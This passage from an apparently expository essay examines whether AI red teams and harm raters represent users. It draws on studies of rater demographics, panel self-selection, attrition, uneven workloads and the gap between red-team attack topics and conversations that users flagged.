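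The true share could be higher, because everyone in the study had to read English well. People who speak only Arabic or Vietnamese may differ more from Americans than their English-speaking neighbours do. But the study also found direct evidence that people within the same country differ. A questionnaire on moral values measured how much participants cared about protecting others from emotional and physical harm. People who scored one point above their country's average on this value rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average had no significant effect.

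Maurer and colleagues later used these data to test whether findings from one sample would hold in a second, similar one. They randomly split the participants into two groups with similar characteristics that had rated the same comments, then looked for effects of traits and wording in each group. About half of the effects they found appeared in both. Some of the others may be real effects that narrowly missed the cutoff in one group, so the two groups were probably more alike than this suggests. Still, a researcher with only one group would have drawn several conclusions about who finds what offensive that the other group did not support.

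### The traits that predict harm ratings

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual traits for AI. Li and colleagues recruited 100 Americans through Prolific and had each of them rate the same 150 prompts. The raters imagined that someone had sent each prompt to an AI assistant and received a helpful and accurate answer. They scored the harm from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather as the example for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as the example for 100. Most of the prompts fell between these extremes because Li and colleagues wanted cases on which people would disagree.

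The researchers recorded ten personal characteristics, from age and income to use of social media, and condensed 21 psychological measures into three broad factors. Together these 13 traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Adding combinations of traits, such as education with political affiliation, raised the figure to 6.9 per cent. Since both figures include the psychological factors, the usual quota variables alone must explain less.

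People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. These were the two strongest positive predictors, and organisers seldom set quotas for either. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ratings. The procedure that chose the predictors dropped race or ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion.

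The result for race is weaker than it looks, because the model had only two categories, White and everyone else. If Black raters were stricter than White raters and Asian raters milder, the two differences could cancel out. Race also mattered for some topics. For instance, a risk to children raised White raters' scores slightly more than other raters' scores.

Li and colleagues rightly point out that raters' traits explain only 2.3 per cent of the variance because most of it lies between prompts by design, and no fact about a rater can explain why one prompt is worse than another. If they had added 50 questions about the weather and 50 about trafficking, the total variance would have grown and the share explained by traits would have shrunk, even with every rater judging the original prompts exactly as before.

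A fairer measure leaves the prompts out and asks how much of the variance between persons the traits explain:

share of between-person variance explained = share of total variance explained by traits ÷ share of total variance that lies between persons

This is also the more useful measure for premise 2, because a quota selects people, not prompts. Li and colleagues do not report how much of their variance lies between raters, so the table uses three assumed values. The last is the figure for individuals in the cross-country study.

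| If differences between persons make up | 13 traits explain | Traits and their combinations explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the total variance | 23% of those differences | 69% |
| 20% | 12% | 34% |
| 39.5% | 6% | 17% |

The traits may therefore matter much more than 2.3 per cent suggests. But the figures in the table are probably too high, because 100 raters are few for a model with this many traits. In an ordinary regression, 13 traits unrelated to harm, such as star signs, would by chance explain about 13 ÷ 99, or 13 per cent, of the differences among 100 people. Twenty-four such predictors, the number in the model with combinations, would explain about 24 per cent. Li and colleagues used a method that reduces this problem by penalising weak predictors but worsens it by picking the best predictors from a longer list. Their model of traits also lacked a baseline for each rater, so its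 significance tests have the same weakness as POPQUORN's.

Another part of the study suggests that people have personal standards of harm that they apply fairly consistently. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, one rater's scores for 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the average scores of all the raters instead. A person's earlier judgements may therefore be the closest equivalent to a past vote, but nobody knows how all users would have scored the same 100 prompts.

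### Harm to oneself and harm to others

PluriHarms asked for a single score, while *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) asked for two. For DIVE, its dataset on AI-generated images, raters scored how harmful or offensive they found an image, and then how harmful or offensive other people would find it, both from 0 to 4. The researchers recruited 637 raters living in the United States or Britain, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. These raters judged 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that had produced it. Trained safety raters had disagreed about many of the images.

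The last two columns of the table give Krippendorff's alpha for raters in the same group and a similar measure of agreement between the group's members and everyone else.

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap | Agreement inside the group | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
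| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every group expected others to see more harm than its own members did. The groups also differed less when they judged harm to others. Black raters scored 0.43 points higher than White raters on harm to themselves, but only 0.20 higher on harm to others. The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also finds a larger difference between the two kinds of score for White annotators than for others, partly because the difference is so small for Black annotators.

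The wording of the question therefore affects how much a quota for gender or ethnicity can achieve. It also affects what the answers mean, since a rater who scores harm to others is guessing. In an earlier analysis of these data, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues noticed that White women often justified their ratings by the effect an image might have on other people, and warned that this could overstate the harm. The evidence is thin, because raters commented on only 8.4 per cent of their ratings and a language model summarised the comments. But an organiser would misread such answers by counting them as the women's own experience of harm.

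Rastogi and colleagues found that raters in the same demographic group, such as women or people under 28, agreed with each other on an image's score hardly more than they agreed with outsiders. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black rater and a White rater it was 0.57, and for the youngest and oldest age groups it was 0.503.

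Low agreement has several causes, some of which don't weaken premise 2. One is that people are inconsistent. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of chatbot conversations in which some raters were invited back after four months. Of the 19 who took part both times, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Each rater gave thousands of answers, so ten changes are few, but 3,199 is a sizeable number. Careless or wavering answers add noise, which tends to average out over many raters. A team's result is biased only if the people who join have lastingly different standards or react differently to the items in question. The 39.5 per cent in the cross-country study is therefore more telling than DIVE's low agreement, because it measures how much higher some people's scores are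 than others' across many comments.

Rastogi and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about demographics, which they call a crucial proxy for different viewpoints. Their best evidence comes from narrower groups, such as Black raters under 28, who agreed more with each other (0.33) than with everyone else (0.24). Even agreement of 0.33 is far from a shared view, and another narrow group, East Asian raters aged 44 and over, agreed less with each other (0.19) than with everyone else (0.23).

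Small differences in averages can also change the verdict on particular images. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set to reach a verdict. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each usually have flagged 24 to 28 that everyone else would have passed as safe. But each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so its five ratings came from nearly the same people in every draw. Some of those images were probably flagged because of a few strict individuals.

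### Raters from the group under attack

Demographics ought to matter most when an output is about the rater's own group. In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues tested this by comparing how often raters from the attacked group and raters from outside it judged that the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Raters from the attacked group | Other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
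| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Members of the attacked group were clearly stricter about hate speech, but the small difference for stereotypes could be due to chance. The paper's text gives other raters' combined rate for the two rules as 30 per cent, but its table gives 39. The table is more plausible because their rate for each rule was 41 per cent, although two rates of 41 can't average 39 either. The combined gap is therefore probably closer to six percentage points than fifteen.

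Only 17 per cent of the dialogues had raters from both sets, so some of the gap between the two sets may come from differences in the dialogues they read.

Members of the attacked group and outsiders also differed in the reasons they wrote. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when a user said something offensive and the chatbot failed to challenge it. Two teams could therefore report the same percentage while objecting to different replies, and a developer who looked only at the percentage would not know which failures to fix.

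Later work shows that members of a targeted group are sometimes more lenient than outsiders when judging posts about that group. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts, with half the ratings from members of the group each post was about and half from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. One possible reason for the higher ratings is that members recognise when a phrase is harmless or when their group has reclaimed a slur. The question may also have affected the ratings, because raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group, so outsiders had to imagine someone else's reaction.

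Suvarna and colleagues also report that members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5 per cent of posts. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance rather than group membership, because each side usually had only three raters per post, and two sets of three people from the same group will often disagree. If 40 per cent of a group would call a post toxic, a random set of three will have a majority for "toxic" 35 per cent of the time, and two such sets will reach opposite verdicts 46 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare the disagreement between members and outsiders with the disagreement between two sets of members.

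### What a filled quota achieves

Leaving a group out can distort the result. In DIVE, the average score for harm to self was about 0.96 when men and women had equal weight. A team of men alone would have reported 0.85, 12 per cent lower. A team of White raters alone would have reported a score 20 per cent below the average for the five ethnic groups weighted equally. Quotas for gender and ethnicity would prevent these errors. A quota for age would barely have changed the average, since the three age groups scored between 0.96 and 0.97.

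The averages also hide the items on which groups differ most. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men do, and they suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate such comments. This would use the budget better than giving every group the same share of every item, if the organiser can predict which items will divide people.

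But filling every quota controls for only a small part of the variation in how people judge harm. Two women of the same age and ethnicity may judge it differently because one has been abused online, cares more about protecting others, or uses the top of the scale more freely. If any of these differences also affects who signs up, the team's answers will be biased even within each demographic cell.

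Organisers who match testers by demographics may also be tempted to treat one tester's view as that of a whole group. Suppose a red team includes one Latina in her twenties, and she calls a reply harmful. Her judgement shows that the reply can hurt someone, but it is poor evidence of what young Latinas in general think. If 60 per cent of them would call the reply harmful, a tester picked at random from the group would give the minority's view four times in ten.

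| Testers from the group, picked at random | Chance that their majority differs from the group's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 25 | 15% |

Even a large study can have too few raters from each group to show how that group judges a single item. DIVE had around 20 raters in each of its 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, but they divided the images among themselves, so each combination usually supplied about one rating per image. That is enough to compare the groups' averages over 1,000 images, but the rating for young Black women on any single image usually comes from about one person. In STAR, two raters from the group attacked with hate speech usually read each dialogue. In half of their ratings, members of the attacked groups judged that the chatbot had broken the rule, so knowing that a rater belonged to the group did not help predict their verdict.

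## Who signs up to red-team, and who stays

Filling a quota doesn't determine which people in each group take part. To become a paid tester, a person usually has to join a panel, notice the task in time, accept a warning about its content and pass any screening. They then have to keep working through unpleasant material. People drop out at every step, possibly for reasons related to how they judge harm.

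### Joining a panel

Any one panel includes only a tiny part of the population. Prolific has about 102,000 active workers in the United States, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly one American adult in 2,600, and an organiser who recruits only through Prolific can't reach the others.

Research on sexual behaviour, another sensitive subject, shows how unusual panel members can be. Erens, Burkill and colleagues (2014), in *Nonprobability Web Surveys to Measure Sexual Behaviors and Attitudes*, compared four surveys of volunteer web panels with Natsal-3, a random-sample British survey with a 58 per cent response rate. Each web survey had about 2,000 people aged 18 to 44 and used quotas for age, sex and whether people lived with a partner. About two-thirds of the main estimates differed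 from Natsal-3's. Differences remained on questions that both groups answered privately on a computer, so embarrassment in front of an interviewer can't explain them all.

Two of the web surveys had extra quotas for characteristics that predicted the answers. One set quotas for how often people drank and what they thought of same-sex relationships. The extra quotas improved the results slightly for men but not for women. They were also hard to fill, although the panels had hundreds of thousands of members. For example, neither company could find enough people who had left school before 17. An organiser who sets a quota for experience of online abuse may have similar trouble.

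Random samples lose people too. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* surveyed young adults from a panel recruited from randomly drawn addresses. The completion rate was 20 per cent, but only 1 per cent after accounting for everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it.

### Matching ages, different views of AI

The closest comparison for attitudes to AI comes from the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard possible AI minds. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to two samples of American adults in late 2024. One was 1,510 people from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. The other was 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and also matched the census on region, education and income.

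| | Prolific | Ipsos and other panels |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 32% | 28% |
| Female | 50% | 51% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Not religious | 36% | 22% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

The Prolific sample was close to the census on age and sex but less so on ethnicity, with 8 per cent Hispanic respondents compared with 19 per cent in the census. The two samples gave significantly different answers to 82 per cent of the survey's items.

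People on Prolific saw less risk from AI, scoring an average of 0.30 points lower on perceived threat after weighting (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.44). Judging by the standard error, this is a small gap, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap in moral concern for AI was nearly half a standard deviation, so the size of the error can vary a lot between questions in the same survey.

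Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much of each gap came from differences in characteristics such as age, income, politics and contact with AI. For perceived threat, the estimate was minus 40 per cent. It is negative because the Prolific sample's characteristics predicted slightly more perceived threat than the other sample's, but its average before weighting was lower, at 4.47 compared with 4.72. Adjusting for the characteristics would widen the gap from 0.25 to 0.35.

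People who read and watched more about AI saw less threat, while people with more direct experience of it saw more. An organiser who set a quota for "familiarity with AI" could therefore push the result either way, depending on how they measured familiarity.

An important weakness of this comparison is that neither sample is random. People had signed up to the Ipsos panels too, so the study shows that two quota samples can disagree, but not which is closer to the truth. If 66 per cent were the true level of support for a ban, the Prolific sample would be nine points out and about as accurate on this question as 28 people drawn at random. Pauketat and colleagues report a much larger effective sample size for it, 1,269, because their figure allows only for unequal weights.

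The survey also describes the public rather than AI users. Chatbot users have all talked with an AI, so Prolific's more experienced members may resemble them more closely in that respect. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show how either sample would judge a particular output.

Recruiting through advertisements can also attract people with more experience of AI. *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025), from the German social science institute GESIS, compares 1,768 people recruited through Facebook or Instagram advertisements with 800 from a national random-sample survey. In late 2023, those recruited through advertisements were twice as likely to use ChatGPT regularly.

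GESIS compared the groups using an average relative difference. If 10 per cent of the random group and 12 per cent of the advertisement group chose an answer, the relative difference would be 20 per cent. The average was 37 per cent for the question about using ChatGPT, but 15 per cent for four statements about AI, such as whether it makes life better. A team can therefore have far more experience of AI than the public without differing as much in its opinions. GESIS does not report adjusting for age or education, so quotas might have removed some of the difference.

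### Noticing the task and accepting the warning

The time of day a survey opens can affect who gets a place. In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, without demographic quotas. British workers took 71 per cent of the 2,500 places, although they make up 32 per cent of active workers in the three countries. Sehgal and colleagues attribute this partly to launching the survey during the British morning. People who had completed fewer than 100 approved tasks were also under-represented. A country quota would have corrected the British share, but not the shortage of these less experienced workers.

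The platform's rules can exclude people from red teaming before they see the task. Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* tells researchers to add specific warnings and to use a filter that shows such studies only to people who have said they are willing to see harmful or upsetting material. These steps protect participants, but the filter gives everyone else in a quota cell no chance of selection, so premise 3 fails.

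An organiser can at least find out how many people the filter removes, because Prolific displays a live count of those who match a study's criteria. If the filter removes a tenth of the women under 35, their absence can change the rate for Prolific's women under 35 by at most ten percentage points. The count does not cover women who are not on Prolific.

Research on content warnings gives little support to the idea that people who have been hurt by similar material will stay away from red-teaming. In a diary study described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded the warnings they saw over a week. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw one looked at the content anyway, and people with a history of trauma or symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) avoided it no more than others.

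Students behaved similarly when researchers offered them an alternative to a literary passage that depicted physical and sexual assault. According to *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, 96 per cent read the original passage. The figure was 96.9 per cent among students who had experienced a related trauma and 97.6 per cent among those whose symptoms suggested PTSD. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* finds that warnings make no difference to whether people engage with distressing material, or sometimes make them more likely to.

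These results are good evidence that not everyone with a painful history will refuse. But participants in both studies had already agreed to take part in research, so the studies missed anyone who avoids research on such subjects. Looking at one post or passage also takes much less commitment than a long job of provoking and rating abuse. Victoria Bridgland, who led the Flinders study, suggests that short, vague warnings arouse curiosity. Prolific asks for explicit warnings, such as "graphic injuries", which leave less to be curious about.

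How a study recruits people may also affect how many of them have been victims. *Sexual violence in the lives of first-year university women in Canada* compares 566 women who joined through psychology research pools with 333 who joined in other ways. The two groups had almost the same average age and share of White women, but 56.0 per cent of the first group and 63.4 per cent of the second reported some form of victimisation. Women in the first group were also less likely to live in university residences, which may account for some of the gap. An organiser who checked only age, sex and ethnicity would have missed the difference in victimisation.

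Screening can be designed to exclude vulnerable people, as in the South Korean project on regional graduates. The excluded volunteers might have judged some outputs more harshly than anyone on the team.

### Staying through distressing material

Red teaming can be harder on people than content moderation. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that moderators review upsetting material that already exists, while red teamers help create new material, often by playing a role in conversation with the model. Many red teamers are not formal employees, so they may also lack health benefits that would pay for support.

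Anthropic's early red team, which worked on models now long out of date, is unusually well documented. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) say they warned attackers about the content and told them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance. People who reviewed other workers' conversations could preview each one and skip it. The reviewers' average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several wrote that they enjoyed the work.

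But the ratings came from an optional survey, with 49 responses from only 15 people. The researchers first sent it after a reviewer had completed ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so anyone who found the work unbearable and quit before then never received it. The ratings show only that the reviewers who stayed and answered mostly felt fine.

Skipping can bias the answers on a single item, even if no rater leaves the project. Suppose 30 of 100 raters would call a reply harmful, but ten of those 30 skip it because it upsets them. The organiser has 20 "harmful" answers out of 90, or 22 per cent. An organiser who recorded the skips can work out that the true share among the 100 is between 20 and 30 per cent. But *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a project whose annotators could skip an article for personal reasons, and none did.

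Raters may also change as they work. A crowdworker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech because it was "exhausting". Another said they might choose "non-hate speech" on days when the world seemed too sensitive. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches, a possible sign that they had stopped thinking about each label.

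This last study involved only three people, who labelled sentiment rather than harm. It supports the claim that long sessions make answers less careful, but not the stronger claim that raters get used to abuse and see less harm in it. They might instead become more sensitive. An organiser could test for either change by showing raters a few of the same items early and late in the job.

### A few people do most of the work

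Quotas control how many people take part, but not how much each person does. In Anthropic's red team, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the others averaged about 30. If the work had been divided equally within each of these two groups, the attacks would have been spread about as widely as if 77 people had contributed equally. The actual equivalent must be fewer than 77 people, because the work was uneven within the groups too.

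Pay encouraged some of this, because most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers reused a template to request insults about one group after another. This can produce many attacks with little variety.

Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey. None was aged 18 to 24, two were 65 or over and one was Hispanic. The data were anonymous, so the researchers could not link workers' demographics to their attacks or tell which demographic groups the 50 busiest workers belonged to. Even a team that filled every quota could get most of its attacks from one demographic group.

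Unequal work can distort harm judgements in the same way. Suppose half of a team's raters are women, who call 40 per cent of outputs harmful, and half are men, who call 20 per cent harmful. The team's overall rate is 30 per cent if everyone gives the same number of ratings, but 24 per cent if the women give only a fifth of the ratings. The organiser can correct this by averaging each person's ratings before averaging across the team, but only if the raters judged comparable items. Maurer and colleagues point out that raters may reflect the population across a whole dataset but not in a given batch or for a given item.

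The concentration was less of a problem for comparing models, which was the main purpose of Anthropic's exercise. Ganguli and colleagues' main findings held when they allowed for differences between individual workers.

### Answers from a chatbot

A tester who fits a quota may still ask a chatbot for the answers. The organiser would then record the chatbot's judgement of harm as that of, say, a woman aged 18 to 34.

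Sehgal and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of submissions. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the affected submissions. About half of the affected submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's optional detector does not check. Researchers paid for all 60 of the affected submissions where the study had clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made.

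Other accounts of AI-generated answers sound much worse. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers rely on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants said they had used one to answer open-ended questions.

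These figures mostly measure different things. If 1 per cent of submissions involve AI, a researcher who collects 60 independent submissions has a 45 per cent chance of receiving at least one that does (1 − 0.99^60). Many workers can also have used AI at some point without using it often, and people are more tempted to use it for writing than for most other tasks.

The rate of AI use in red teaming may be higher than 1 per cent. The workers had agreed to share their histories, and about three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not observe. Workers were more likely to use AI on longer and better-paid tasks, and red-team tasks are often longer than a short survey. But the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the rate among all Prolific workers could be lower.

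If chatbots supplied 1 per cent of a team's harm judgements, the team's overall harm rate could change by at most one percentage point. The danger is greater if a rater who delegates every judgement to a chatbot also does much of the team's work, or is one of only a few raters in a quota cell.

### Which way the bias runs

A red team might understate harm because platforms filter out people who don't want to see upsetting content, and testers who find the work painful may leave. The Prolific sample also saw less risk from AI. But advertising for people to find harmful outputs may attract those who already worry about them or have encountered a lot of abuse online, which could lead the team to overstate harm. In PluriHarms, raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings.

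These effects multiply from one step to the next. Let p be the true share of users who would call an output harmful, and let r be how likely those users are to get through all the steps, relative to everyone else. Then

share of the team who say "harmful" = r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

The table uses invented ratios for three steps and a true share of 30 per cent.

| Volunteering | Accepting the warning | Staying | All three (r) | Team reports |
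|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 29% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 46% |

Small differences at each step can add up to a large error if they all point the same way, or nearly cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

None of the studies measures r for a red team, but the Sentience Institute's comparison gives a rough idea of its size. The ratio of supporters to opponents of a ban on sentient AI was about 0.68 times as high in the Prolific sample as in the other sample. If people who see harm in a reply were under-represented to the same degree, a true share of 30 per cent would appear as 23 per cent. But a view on banning a technology is not a judgement about whether a reply is harmful, and the other sample may have been wrong too.

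An error of several percentage points is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would usually be upward or downward, so an organiser has no good grounds for adjusting a team's figure by a standard amount. The direction may even vary between items, since a person who volunteers because of past harassment could be unusually strict about insults but typical when judging medical advice.

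## Attack transcripts, ordinary conversations and the margin of error

The last three premises are that the items represent what users encounter (premise 4), that raters judge them as users would (premise 5), and that there are enough people and items to support a precise estimate (premise 6).

### Attacks compared with conversations that users flagged

STAR provides direct evidence on premise 4. Weidinger and colleagues compared its dialogues with those of two other red teams, Anthropic's early one and the volunteers at DEF CON in 2023, and with real conversations from 2023 that users had flagged for unwanted AI behaviour. They randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each set, used software to map similar ones close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters. Reviewers then labelled each cluster. The table shows the share of each set in seven of the clusters.

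| Cluster | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | 0% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 17.6% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 14.2% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Gender or race bias, women | 2.1% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Racism | 1.7% | 16.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
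| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The largest gap is in advice and recommendations (the first row), which accounted for 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations but only 52 of STAR's 3,976 dialogues, 20 of Anthropic's 3,767 and 16 of DEF CON's 3,883.

One can measure the overlap between two sets by adding up the smaller of their two shares in each of the 20 clusters. The overlap with the conversations that users flagged is 31 per cent for STAR, 30 per cent for Anthropic's red team and 45 per cent for DEF CON's. About 69 per cent of STAR's dialogues would have to move to another cluster to match the mix of flagged conversations.

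For STAR, much of the difference is deliberate, because attackers were instructed to target hate speech and stereotypes. Anthropic's workers chose their own topics, but their choices clustered around crime, sexual stories and malicious requests. So giving attackers more freedom doesn't make their conversations resemble the ones users complain about.

The comparison is crude because the clusters may reflect style as well as subject, and the conversations came from different systems. STAR's participants also couldn't upload files, which may help explain why none of their dialogues fell into the images and software cluster. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for advice. Correcting that gap by weighting would mean counting each of STAR's 52 advice dialogues about 23 times, and there would still be no dialogues to weight in the images and software cluster.

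The way people build red-teaming datasets makes such gaps likely. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, 20 of whom treated red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. They judged a dataset by how often its attacks succeeded, how much of the space it covered and how varied it was. A dataset that covers rare and common failures equally well is useful to an engineer, but it can't show how often users encounter either. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single exchanges, which leaves out harm that builds up over a long conversation. Only three worked in industry, so company red teams may differ.

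### Why flagged conversations are not ordinary use

Flagged conversations are closer to ordinary use than attacks are, but they are still not a representative sample, because users flag a conversation only if they notice a problem and bother to report it. Suppose 500 conversations contain false medical advice and another 500 contain insults. If users flag 1 per cent of the false advice and 20 per cent of the insults, the company will receive 5 reports of false advice and 100 of insults. Insults would then make up 95 per cent of the reports but only half of the harmful conversations.

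Some flags also have little to do with harm. About 16 per cent of the flagged conversations fall into clusters where the system refused or was unable to respond, and many of those users were probably just annoyed. But a user who asks for a cruel joke about a neighbour and gets one has no reason to flag it.

Weidinger and colleagues don't report what share of all conversations users flagged, or which users flagged them. Without that information, researchers can use the flagged conversations to find kinds of failure that red teams miss, but not to estimate how common any of them is.

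### Readers, attackers and people who need an answer

Even with the right conversations, ratings may depend on whether the rater took part in the conversation or only read it. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) tested this in *Online vs Offline*. They used 1,920 existing dialogues in which people had role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the chatbot on qualities such as politeness and empathy. In October 2023 they paid crowdworkers to read the dialogues and answer the same questions, with three readers for each dialogue.

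The correlation between the readers' scores and the participants' scores for the same dialogue was only 0.32, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Participants had also rated the chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, but the readers' scores showed no such difference. Part of the mismatch is noise, because the readers hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.11). When OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the same dialogues using detailed instructions, its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' scores. The transcripts therefore seem to contain more information about the participants' experience than the human readers' scores captured.

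When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average scores for each chatbot instead of scores for single dialogues, the correlation rose to 0.97, though the rank orders matched less closely. Readers may therefore be able to tell a well-liked chatbot from a disliked one but be poor judges of how a single conversation felt to the person in it.

This experiment concerned the quality of chatbots, not harm, and the participants acted out situations someone else had written. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in posts whose writers had already labelled their own. The paper too reports limitations in the outsiders' labels, but notes that nobody can check from outside whether a writer's own label is right. Both studies give reason to doubt that a stranger's rating can replace a user's, but neither shows whether strangers see more or less harm than users do.

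Attacking a chatbot could make people either less or more likely to call its replies harmful. Someone who has spent a quarter of an hour coaxing a chatbot into an insult may be too pleased to feel hurt, or may call the insult harmful because that counts as a success. The results of Singapore's 2024 challenge can't separate this effect from those of its points system and written guide. A project like STAR could, because its attackers recorded whether the chatbot had broken the rule before raters judged the same dialogue, and it paid everyone for their time, not for successful attacks.

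An attack can also affect the judgement of people who only read it. STAR's raters were instructed on the form to consider what the chatbot did and ignore whether the user had broken the rule, but some still argued that the attacker was to blame for tricking the chatbot. Raters couldn't make that argument if a chatbot insulted someone who had asked an innocent question, so they may judge the same words more leniently in an attack than in ordinary use.

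When raters apply a written policy, their ratings can differ from their own reactions. One STAR rater read a story about violence against slaves and decided the chatbot had not broken the rule, because the story described violence without encouraging it. That is a reasonable reading of the rule, but the rater could still have found the story upsetting, and the form had no question about that.

The gap is probably widest when the user needs help. Someone who asks about chest pain and gets a soothing but false answer may see nothing wrong with it. STAR gave dialogues about medical rules to medical professionals, who would be much more likely to notice the danger. They can judge how harmful the advice is better than users can, but their ratings are less useful for learning how harmful users think it is. Users can also notice harm that raters miss, as when a curt reply hurts a grieving person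 but looks harmless to someone rating many transcripts.

### Items are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised a common mistake in research on language. A researcher might find that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, check that the result would probably hold for other people, and conclude that nouns are easier to read than verbs. But the words are also a sample, and another 20 nouns might have given a different result. Clark called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the researcher treats the chosen words as if they were the only ones of interest.

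In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and found that tests which allow for chance variation only among people, or only among words, can in extreme cases produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. A test designed to produce a false positive 5% of the time could then produce one half the time.

A red team that reports an average harm rate over a few dozen outputs has the same problem. If it draws both its raters and its items at random, and spreads the ratings evenly over them, then

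variance of the average = rater variance ÷ number of raters + item variance ÷ number of items + residual variance ÷ number of ratings

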